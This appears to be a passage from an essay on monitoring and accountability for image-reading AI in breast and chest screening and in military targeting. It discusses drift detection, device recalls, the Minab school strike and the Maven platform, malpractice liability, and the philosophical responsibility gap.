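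The team then altered the chest X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as adding blur or noise and rotating the images. The check on the lists raised an alarm in 97% of the tests, and the check on outputs did so in 52%. Measures of the outputs better predicted how much the classifier's probabilities would worsen, but a measure of the lists best predicted a fall in AUROC. Running both checks therefore seems sensible. However, the alterations were artificial, and both classifiers had failed the team's quality requirement before the experiment began.

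Confidence may be a more useful signal. At the hospital where Guan and Zhou's model failed, its probabilities clustered around 0.5, and a simple measure of confidence closely followed the fall in accuracy. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) also reports a drift score that closely tracked performance, though in an experiment with artificial drift. Confidence is only useful if it falls as the model gets worse, and the Air Force's targeting tool still had high confidence when it was mostly wrong.

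The largest test on real images used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) found that a combined check on images and outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, after a delay, while the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed. The stable AUROC isn't fully reassuring because it covers only the 14 findings the classifier was trained to report. A classifier can label a new disease as normal while its score on those findings stays the same.

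The check also needed many images. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of men, the check never clearly detected the change in samples of 500 X-rays, and in samples of 4,000 it did so only at an increase of 40%. A large radiology provider takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

Kore and colleagues recommend using a drift alarm to decide when to collect new labels and measure accuracy again. This is a good use of the alarm, as long as the hospital still takes its scheduled sample in months without alarms.

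### Vara's ATMON

Vara has built several of these checks into a product called ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring). According to the company, ATMON monitors each site's operating point (the balance between sensitivity and specificity that the threshold produces), along with changes in mammography hardware, system health, daily performance signals, and the rates of cancer detection and call-backs. Vara says that if these move outside set limits, the site returns to full reading by radiologists. The company also says it has tracked every clinical case since its first in Germany in 2019.

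The Next Web reports that Vara credits this monitoring more than the model for its autonomous triage certificate. The company also offers ATMON to customers who don't let the software close cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

Vara's announcement doesn't give the limits, how many times a site has crossed them, or how long ATMON takes to detect a fault. Detection could be slow for the most important signal, the number of cancers found. If a site finds ten cancers a month and the software starts to miss a fifth of them, the monthly count falls to eight. Chance alone moves the count by about three in either direction, so the fall could take most of a year to stand out.

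Hardware and score changes show up much sooner, but they don't reveal whether the software is missing cancers. Somebody has to re-read a sample of the closed examinations to find that out, and Vara doesn't list this among its checks.

Returning to full reading also requires enough radiologists. If the software closes 60% of examinations, switching it off immediately multiplies the number that radiologists must read by two and a half. A programme that has cut staff to match the lighter workload may be unable to use this safeguard. Programmes also need a plan for re-reading the examinations that the software closed between the start of the fault and the alarm.

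### Product recalls and incident reports

National records can also help identify failing systems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half of those within 458 days of authorisation. The recalled devices included 30 of the 692 used in radiology.

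In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Of these recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

Both studies found more recalls among devices without a reported clinical study. In Ren's data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without such a study and 2.6% of devices with one. Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors push these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that large companies have more customers to find faults and more staff to act on them.

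The low totals don't show that decline is rare. Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, so many of the faults may have had nothing to do with image analysis. A threshold that is wrong at one hospital, as in Grampian, would probably not lead to a recall. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in the FDA's incident database or in the safety notices of 18 European countries, so someone watching those sources would have had no warning of their recalls.

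The incident database, MAUDE, has other problems. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports linked to AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Of these, 594 concerned a product that identifies microbes and another that measures blood sugar, neither of which reads scans. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but in their table the four largest product codes account for only 82%.

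Whoever files a report must classify the event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. None of these categories suits a slow decline in performance, or a system that works badly for one group of patients. Both reported deaths were of people who used the blood-sugar product, and their relatives didn't attribute the deaths to it. The date of the event was missing from 32% of the reports and the location from all of them. Errors also reach the database only if someone notices them, so a radiologist who doesn't know that the software missed a tumour won't report it.

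### The FDA's questions and the replies

In the autumn of 2025, the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how hospitals and companies monitor AI devices in use, including what they measure, where the data come from, what triggers a closer look, and how they respond to a decline. It observed that developers mostly evaluate these devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. The agency stressed that the document was neither guidance nor a proposal.

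Manufacturers replied that the existing rules are enough. AdvaMed, a trade association, argued that the FDA should use companies' quality management systems instead of building a new framework for AI, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Another association, MDMA, pointed out that the rules already require companies to monitor feedback, handle complaints and deal with faulty products.

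But complaints mostly reveal noisy failures like the one in Grampian, not a drop in alerts that conceals missed disease. RAPS also lists complaint handling and feedback among the most common problems FDA inspectors have found under the revised quality rules, which took effect in 2026. That finding covers all medical devices, not AI in particular.

The manufacturers are right that the FDA can ask for more without a separate framework. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* (Yoo and Bailey, 2025) explains that the agency's January 2025 draft guidance already placed performance monitoring plans inside the quality system. The more important question is whether these plans must include a way to measure misses.

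The American Hospital Association also wanted the FDA to build on existing rules, with closer monitoring of the riskiest devices. But it asked for changes to incident reports to capture problems specific to AI, such as drift. According to the trade magazine 24x7, it warned that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to oversee complex systems. This is a strong argument for giving manufacturers much of the monitoring, since a small hospital can't re-read 600 X-rays a month for every product it owns.

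The FDA returned to the subject in April 2026, when the petition's terms on monitoring were among its reasons for refusing Harrison.ai's request.

### The radiologists' registry

A hospital can also compare its results with those of other hospitals. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry called Assess-AI, which collects the software's results, the radiologists' reports and details of the equipment. A language model extracts the findings from each report, and the registry calculates how often the software and the radiologist agreed. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, fees range from $1,500 to $12,500 depending on practice size, plus $500 for registration.

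The registry can help a hospital notice that agreement between the software and radiologists has dropped on one scanner or after one update, which a single radiologist would struggle to see. But it doesn't measure accuracy, because if the software and the radiologist both miss a blood clot, the case still counts as a success. Automation bias makes this more likely. The ACR acknowledges the limits of the method by calling the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth".

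Assess-AI covers bleeding in the head, clots in the lungs, collapsed lungs and about ten other uses, according to ACR (2026). It covers breast density but not breast cancer detection. When the college's chief executive spoke to Radiology Business for *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, only four health systems were sending data to Assess-AI. By then, 22 systems with 965 facilities had joined ARCH-AI, a programme that recognises practices with the staff and procedures to manage AI.

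The ACR's council approved a practice guideline on choosing, testing and monitoring imaging AI products at its 2026 meeting. A formal accreditation programme could follow around 2027, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*.

### Learning the truth after a strike

Hospitals often learn eventually whether the system's label was right, but an intelligence agency may never find out. A strike can destroy the evidence, and video taken afterwards may show a burning vehicle without showing whether it was a missile launcher or a water truck. The agency learns that the system missed a launcher only if the launcher fires or another source finds it.

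Accounts of who died are often disputed, as at Barisha, or incomplete, as near Jamaame. The US military's assessment of the strike at Minab was only preliminary. If a team waited for settled casualty findings before checking its models, it would leave any faulty model in use for months or years.

Random sampling of cleared images won't help much either. In the earlier example of a search through a million image tiles, the looser threshold missed ten launchers among about 999,000 cleared tiles, so an analyst would have to check about 100,000 tiles to find one missed launcher.

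When analysts find a launcher by any means, they can search for it in earlier images of the same place and check whether the system had marked it. This measures misses directly, though only for launchers that somebody eventually found. An agency can also photograph its own vehicles on training grounds in different weather and terrain, and run the system on those images every month.

Analysts' corrections are another source of information, since users of the Maven Smart System validate or reject the labels they see. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, soldiers worked directly with the developers. In daily operations, corrections have to pass from the office that runs the platform to NGA, and no public document appears to explain how they reach the people who retrain the models.

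Retraining on these corrections can also introduce errors. If an officer with 36 seconds to decide accepts a water truck as a launcher, the next model may label similar trucks as launchers. When the software misses a launcher, there is no label to correct, so the miss doesn't enter the training data. Over several rounds, the model could raise fewer false alarms but miss more launchers, and its users would notice only the drop in false alarms. NGA can guard against this by testing each new version on images that independent analysts have searched in full, and by keeping those images out of training.

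## Investigating a harmful error and deciding who answers for it

Monitoring looks for trends across thousands of images, but an investigation usually starts with one person who has come to harm. By then everyone knows how the case ended, and the investigator has to work out what people and software had in front of them beforehand. Six questions trace the error from the picture to the act:

1. What did the image show? Experts should judge the original image mixed in with others, without knowing which one led to harm. A tumour is easier to see for someone who knows where it later grew.
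2. What did the system report? The investigator needs the label or score, the threshold and the software version from that day, because the current version may give a different answer.
3. What did the reader see? The system may have raised an alert that never reached the reader's screen, or reached it after the reader had signed.
4. What did the records say? A patient's earlier report or a database entry for a building can be out of date even when the picture is current.
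5. Who could have stopped the act? This covers everyone who had the authority to intervene, and whether they also had the time and information to do so.
6. Which logs survive? The investigator should copy them on the first day, before software or staff overwrite them.

The cause of the error determines what needs fixing. If the system missed an object in a clear image, the fault may lie in the model or its threshold. If the record attached to the image was wrong, retraining the model won't prevent the next error.

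### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The most detailed count, in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), is 156 deaths: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a clinic worker. Iranian state media had earlier reported 182. US officials describe two missiles, while Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* describes three.

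Satellite images showed that the site had changed. The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. According to Just Security, a fence went up between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016, the watchtowers came down, and the school got three public entrances. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls beside a soccer pitch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. A December 2025 image shows many people apparently playing in the yard, according to 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a Chinese news agency's account of CNN's reporting.

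No public evidence shows that a vision model misread the site, or even that anyone ran one on it before the strike. But the Maven Smart System did handle the site. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the site went into the platform with its old military classification and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

It is less clear what the reviewers saw. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, the imagery's age doesn't fully explain the mistake, because the painted walls and the pitch were already visible in 2018. The reviewers may have looked too briefly or trusted the label over the picture.

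### The outdated record

The label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the US military's target database. Officers at Central Command used the DIA's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), which cites the New York Times.

Accounts differ on what the officers thought the building was. One person familiar with the strike said the military had identified it as a factory, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission later said the US had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. Both accounts could be partly true if an old label made the site look military and newer intelligence made it look urgent. The Pentagon would have to release its records to settle the question.

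One analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them, but in a system not connected to the main database. According to The Decoder, that database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

The military also had more general warnings. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that three people told CNN the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old entries, and that senior commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly. Analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left many fixed sites unverified. Starting with launchers was reasonable because they can move within hours, but a fixed site with a ten-year-old record still needed a check before an attack.

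Officials gave the Los Angeles Times a different explanation. They said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies, though it isn't clear why. If both accounts are right, some people overrode a warning, while others assumed the record was sound because Maven hadn't flagged it. The second mistake is a form of automation bias, although it concerned a database entry rather than an image.

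### Who could have stopped the strike

Every entry in the target database has a number and an agency assigned to keep it current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post, whose report ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the agency for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. The same person said the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the staff. Hundreds of locations were added to the target list in the weeks before the attack.

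Military lawyers also review targets, but a lawyer relying on the same database would have seen the same wrong label. US doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It isn't known whether Central Command used it here. A former senior intelligence official, cited by The Decoder, called it unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

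The schedule left little time for any of these checks. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had condensed hours of work on the target lists into several minutes. If an analyst needs 30 minutes to compare a site's latest image with its database entry, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or one working day for about 63 analysts. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent thousands of hours identifying sites, so a check on this scale seems feasible if it had been planned.

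A civilian-harm team might also have caught the error. After Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams, Central Command's shrank from ten people to one. ProPublica reports that the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. Staff at a separate centre that supports such teams across the military fell from more than thirty to seven, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026).

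No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that this was partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine, and they included mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target. A review might not have found the school, but a team whose job includes looking for schools had a better chance of finding it than a lawyer reading the old label.

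### The unpublished investigation

Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that the US was responsible. DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence in the third stage, but nobody had ordered that review by early July, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Central Command also restricted access to the interviews with service members to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have learned from the interviews.

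A US official gave Cohen another explanation, that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. This is a reasonable way to stop agencies from investigating their own mistakes, but it doesn't explain why the findings have stayed secret for so long. The investigating officer submitted a first version in April. In September the report was still unreleased, although officials told the Los Angeles Times that it had been nearly complete for several months. In late November, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon still hadn't disclosed the conclusions.

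Maven's own logs would be the most useful evidence of the software's role. They could show which image and label appeared, whether a warning appeared, who dismissed it and how long the approval took. It isn't publicly known whether such logs survive. Investigators can't assume they do, because the military couldn't tell whether AI had played a part in the 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

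### Competing accounts of the cause

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They said people missed the changes in the satellite images and overlooked public information about the school, or failed to add it to the database. Software that compares images over time might have caught the new walls, but human reviewers would normally have requested that check only after noticing something odd.

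The available evidence supports this view on image recognition. But the article appeared in March, six months before officials said some staff had expected Maven to find stale data. A platform can contribute to an error without misreading an image if it moves an old label through the process quickly and users believe it has checked the label. Just Security raises the same possibility, though it notes that officials had called an AI cause unlikely.

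Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This shows that such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had a duty to supply it earlier. The company and the command should have agreed in writing whether Maven checked the age of a record, and the screen should have shown users whether it did.

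In September, the UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, which is worse than negligence. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, so the missile had not missed the base next door.

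The US State Department said it gives the report no credibility, and the White House says the United States doesn't target civilians. President Trump first suggested that Iran might have fired the missiles. In July he accepted that old intelligence or a US mistake was possible, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

Whether the strike was a crime depends largely on what commanders knew. Just Security's analysis, written before CNN reported on the ignored alerts, considers a war-crimes conviction unlikely because the relevant international rules require intent and knowledge. It also expects a case based on command responsibility to fail unless somebody had specifically warned commanders about the wrong label. The later reports describe alerts about old records in general, which makes recklessness more plausible but does not prove that any commander knew about the school. Just Security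 considers dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law, a more realistic charge. Negligence can be enough for that charge, but a prosecutor must show that a particular person had a duty to check the record and failed to do so.

### Barisha and Kabul

The role of Maven's computer vision is clearer in the 2019 strike at Barisha, Syria, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven reportedly detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the attack that followed killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. The dispute is over whether the men were a threat, not whether Maven's label was correct.

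Without the software's detection, US forces might never have attacked the vehicle at Barisha, but an audit that counted only wrong labels would record the case as a success for the software. An investigator therefore has to ask both whether an alert was accurate and what people did because of it.

US personnel misread the video themselves in Kabul on 29 August 2021. They followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing a bombing, and they mistook water containers for explosives. The drone strike killed the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, including seven children. The Air Force's inspector general reviewed the strike, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found that a child had been visible in the video about two minutes before the launch. The inspector general found no violation of the laws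 of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

The Kabul strike shows that removing software wouldn't remove this kind of error. The Pentagon admitted the mistake after 19 days, which shows that it can do so quickly. The Los Angeles Times notes that the Biden administration then built up the civilian-harm teams that Hegseth later cut.

| | Barisha, 2019 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
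| What people got wrong | Disputed: whether the vehicle was a threat | What the car was carrying | What the building was used for |
| Known role of computer vision | Reportedly found the vehicle | None reported | None reported |
| Official response | Rejected Barakat's claim | Admitted the error | Has not published its findings |

### How the law divides blame for a missed cancer

When a radiologist and a computer vision system both miss a cancer, the patient can bring claims against several parties. The main claim against the radiologist is negligence. In the US and Britain, the patient has to prove that the radiologist owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and caused harm as a result. Missing a cancer isn't automatically negligent, because competent radiologists miss some.

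A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees. It can also be negligent itself, for example by installing software without testing it locally, or by leaving the threshold unchanged after an update that altered the scores. In the Scottish case of the updated X-ray machines, the readers could not easily find out why the scores had changed. If a similar fault led to missed cancers, a claim would be better directed at the hospital or the manufacturer than at the radiologist.

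The manufacturer can face a product liability claim if its software had a defective design or inadequate warnings. A tendency to miss cancers in images from one make of scanner could support either argument, particularly if the company knew and didn't tell its customers. American manufacturers often argue that they only had to warn the doctor, who then decides how to use the product. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

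How a device reached the market affects these claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims over devices with full premarket approval. Most imaging software is instead cleared through the 510(k) process, which generally doesn't give manufacturers this protection. This is because the court had ruled in 1996 that a finding of equivalence to an older product isn't a federal safety requirement.

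A jury can divide the blame. If it awards $1 million and assigns 60% to the radiologist, 25% to the hospital and 15% to the manufacturer, they owe $600,000, $250,000 and $150,000. In some states the patient can collect the whole sum from one of them, who must then recover the rest from the others. The hospital's contract with the manufacturer may shift the cost again, so the hospital should read the liability clauses before buying.

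Proving that the software caused the miss is difficult. In Taib's experiment, readers missed 61% of the software's missed cancers when they could see its output, compared with 29% without it. If those rates applied in a real clinic, and the software never helped on such cases, it would have caused about 52% of the readers' misses:

(61 − 29) / 61 ≈ 52%

Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, so 52% would only just be enough. The experiment had ten readers and the explanation for the drop is uncertain, so it couldn't settle a lawsuit. A log showing that the radiologist had marked the tumour and then deleted the mark after seeing the software's output would be much stronger evidence.

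The patient must also prove that the delay made a difference. Suppose an earlier diagnosis would have given her a 40% chance of survival and the delay cut it to 20%. Under the traditional rule, her family may recover nothing for her death, because she would probably have died even with the earlier diagnosis. Some US states allow compensation for the lost chance itself.

### What mock jurors decided

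In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to judge an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or a cancer. Participants read different versions of the case, which varied in whether the radiologist had used AI and what it had found. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

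| | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Compared with using no AI, overruling a correct alert raised the share of people who blamed the radiologist by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. When the radiologist agreed with the software, the share fell by only 6 points for the bleed and 2 for the cancer, which is small enough to be chance in groups of this size.

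Participants who also learned how often the software was wrong were more lenient. This matters in screening because most alerts are false, as were 497 of the 551 in the earlier example of 10,000 women. If a radiologist correctly dismissed almost all of those 497 but wrongly dismissed one real alert, the jury would hear about that one mistake. Unless jurors learn how often the system's alerts are correct, radiologists have a reason to call back every woman it flags, which makes their review much less useful. Hospitals should therefore record the software's local error rates for use in court as well as for monitoring.

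The participants read short descriptions and decided alone. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. Comparing the versions is more informative, because the participants' answers changed when only the AI's role changed.

No published judgment appears to have decided who is liable when a doctor and an imaging AI system miss a disease, or when a doctor overrules the system. The closest cases concern other software. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a US appeals court revived a claim that the confusing design of a hospital's ordering software had delayed oxygen checks on a patient who suffered brain damage after surgery. It did so even though a doctor had entered the order, but it didn't find the software company liable.

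### When no doctor reads the image

If software closes a case without a radiologist reading the image, the patient has no radiologist's reading to challenge. Her claim has to be about earlier decisions, such as letting the software close such cases, the choice of threshold, the local testing or the monitoring. The hospital and the manufacturer take on most of the legal risk that a radiologist would otherwise carry.

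The American Medical Association said in 2019 that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and carry suitable insurance. The company behind IDx-DR, an autonomous retinal system, has said it accepts liability for its product's errors. Developer liability gives the party that can improve the software a financial reason to do so. Hospitals should still be liable if they use the software on patients outside its approved use.

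Responsibility is harder to assign when everything works as intended. In the invented screening programme from earlier, the software closed 60,000 examinations, 12 of which included a cancer. If the programme knew this rate, tested it properly and judged it acceptable, a court may find neither negligence nor a defect, and the 12 women could receive nothing. Sweden's patient insurance is a partial model because it compensates many avoidable injuries without requiring proof of negligence. A programme could set up a fund for patients whose cancers its software misses, paid for with the money saved on reading examinations.

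The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, should make claims against manufacturers easier. It expressly treats software as a product, and patients don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

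### Redress for a patient and for a survivor of a strike

The family of someone killed by a US strike has few ways to get answers and money compared with a patient in a country with working courts.

| | Patient with a missed finding | Survivor of a US strike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding out what happened | Medical records, and software logs through a court order | Whatever the military chooses to release |
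| Suing for compensation | The doctor, hospital or manufacturer | US law blocks most claims from combat abroad |
| Payment without a lawsuit | Settlement or patient insurance | A voluntary payment by the military |
| Punishment of individuals | Medical regulators and, rarely, criminal courts | Courts martial or war-crimes prosecutions |

The patient's route is still slow and expensive, and she may never learn that software was involved unless the hospital tells her. But she can force the other side to produce evidence, while a family in Minab has no comparable power over the Pentagon.

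The law that lets people sue the US government doesn't cover claims that arise from wartime combat or that arise abroad. Courts have often extended similar protection to military contractors, so a suit against Palantir would face many of the same obstacles. Congress has allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on voluntary payments for civilian harm, which families can't demand and which don't require the US to admit fault. If the whole sum went to the families of the 156 people in ABC Color's count, it would come to about $19,000 per death.

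Victims have broader rights under international law. Human Rights Watch says a government that violates the laws of war must make full reparation, and Amnesty International (2026) says victims' families have a right to truth and justice as well as compensation. But no court can easily order the US to pay. The UN mission can't bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

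Families and the Iranian government are trying other legal routes. On 24 November a court in Tehran held the first hearing in the families' claim for compensation from the US government, ABC Color reports. Even if the families won, they would probably have trouble collecting the money. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports an Iranian vice president as saying that Iran had begun legal action in the US and four European countries and was considering the International Criminal Court. Neither Iran nor the US belongs to that court.

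In the US, Congress can seek accountability when courts can't. According to Hindustan Times' *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Effort in House*, Hegseth's critics included the Minab strike and the dismantling of civilian protection in articles of impeachment, but the House voted 211 to 204 on 10 November to send the articles to a committee, blocking them for now. Impeachment could remove an official, but it wouldn't compensate a family or identify who left the record uncorrected.

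### Does AI leave nobody responsible?

Some philosophers argue that AI creates harms that nobody can fairly be blamed for. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias reasons that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. The makers of a learning machine can't foresee everything it will do, and its operators can't control each output. Matthias concludes that neither group may deserve the blame when the machine causes harm.

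Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). It seems unfair to blame the programmer for choices by the weapon that they couldn't foresee, or the commander for choices they couldn't control. Punishing the machine makes no sense, since it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because waging war justly requires someone to be responsible for each death.

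One reply to Matthias's argument is that people can accept duties before the harm occurs. A screening programme can't predict which woman's cancer the software will miss, but it can estimate how many cancers the software will miss in a year. Whoever chooses the threshold knowing that estimate is responsible for the choice. Similarly, a commander who uses a detector with a known error rate can be responsible for using it without a second source, even if no one could have predicted the particular mistake. This reply weakens the argument considerably, because most decisions about such systems concern rates and procedures rather than single outputs.

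Minab also fits the argument poorly. On the public evidence, no learning machine behaved in a way its makers couldn't foresee. Old records, unconnected databases and rushed reviews are familiar problems. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map. It is hard to say who is responsible because many people each handled a small part of the process, and some expected software to check the work. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it existed long before AI.

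In the Minab case, the target database already assigned an agency to keep each record current, yet the relevant record stayed wrong for about a decade. Assigning a duty does little if the people who hold it lack the time to perform it, or if nobody outside can find out who they were. Organisations may also assign the duty to whoever is easiest to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. An officer with 36 seconds per target could easily end up in that position.

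An organisation can reduce both risks by linking each duty to a control in the software. Every target record could have a named owner and an expiry date. After that date, the platform would block the target from moving forward until someone checks a current image or a senior officer overrides the block, recording their name and reason. In a hospital, the person who approves the threshold could sign for the expected number of misses, and a change of scanner or software version could suspend that approval.

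Controls like these would let an investigator identify who made each decision and what that person knew, but they wouldn't oblige anyone to act on the findings. A hospital's patients can ask a court to compel action, while the families in Minab still depend largely on the government that carried out the strike.
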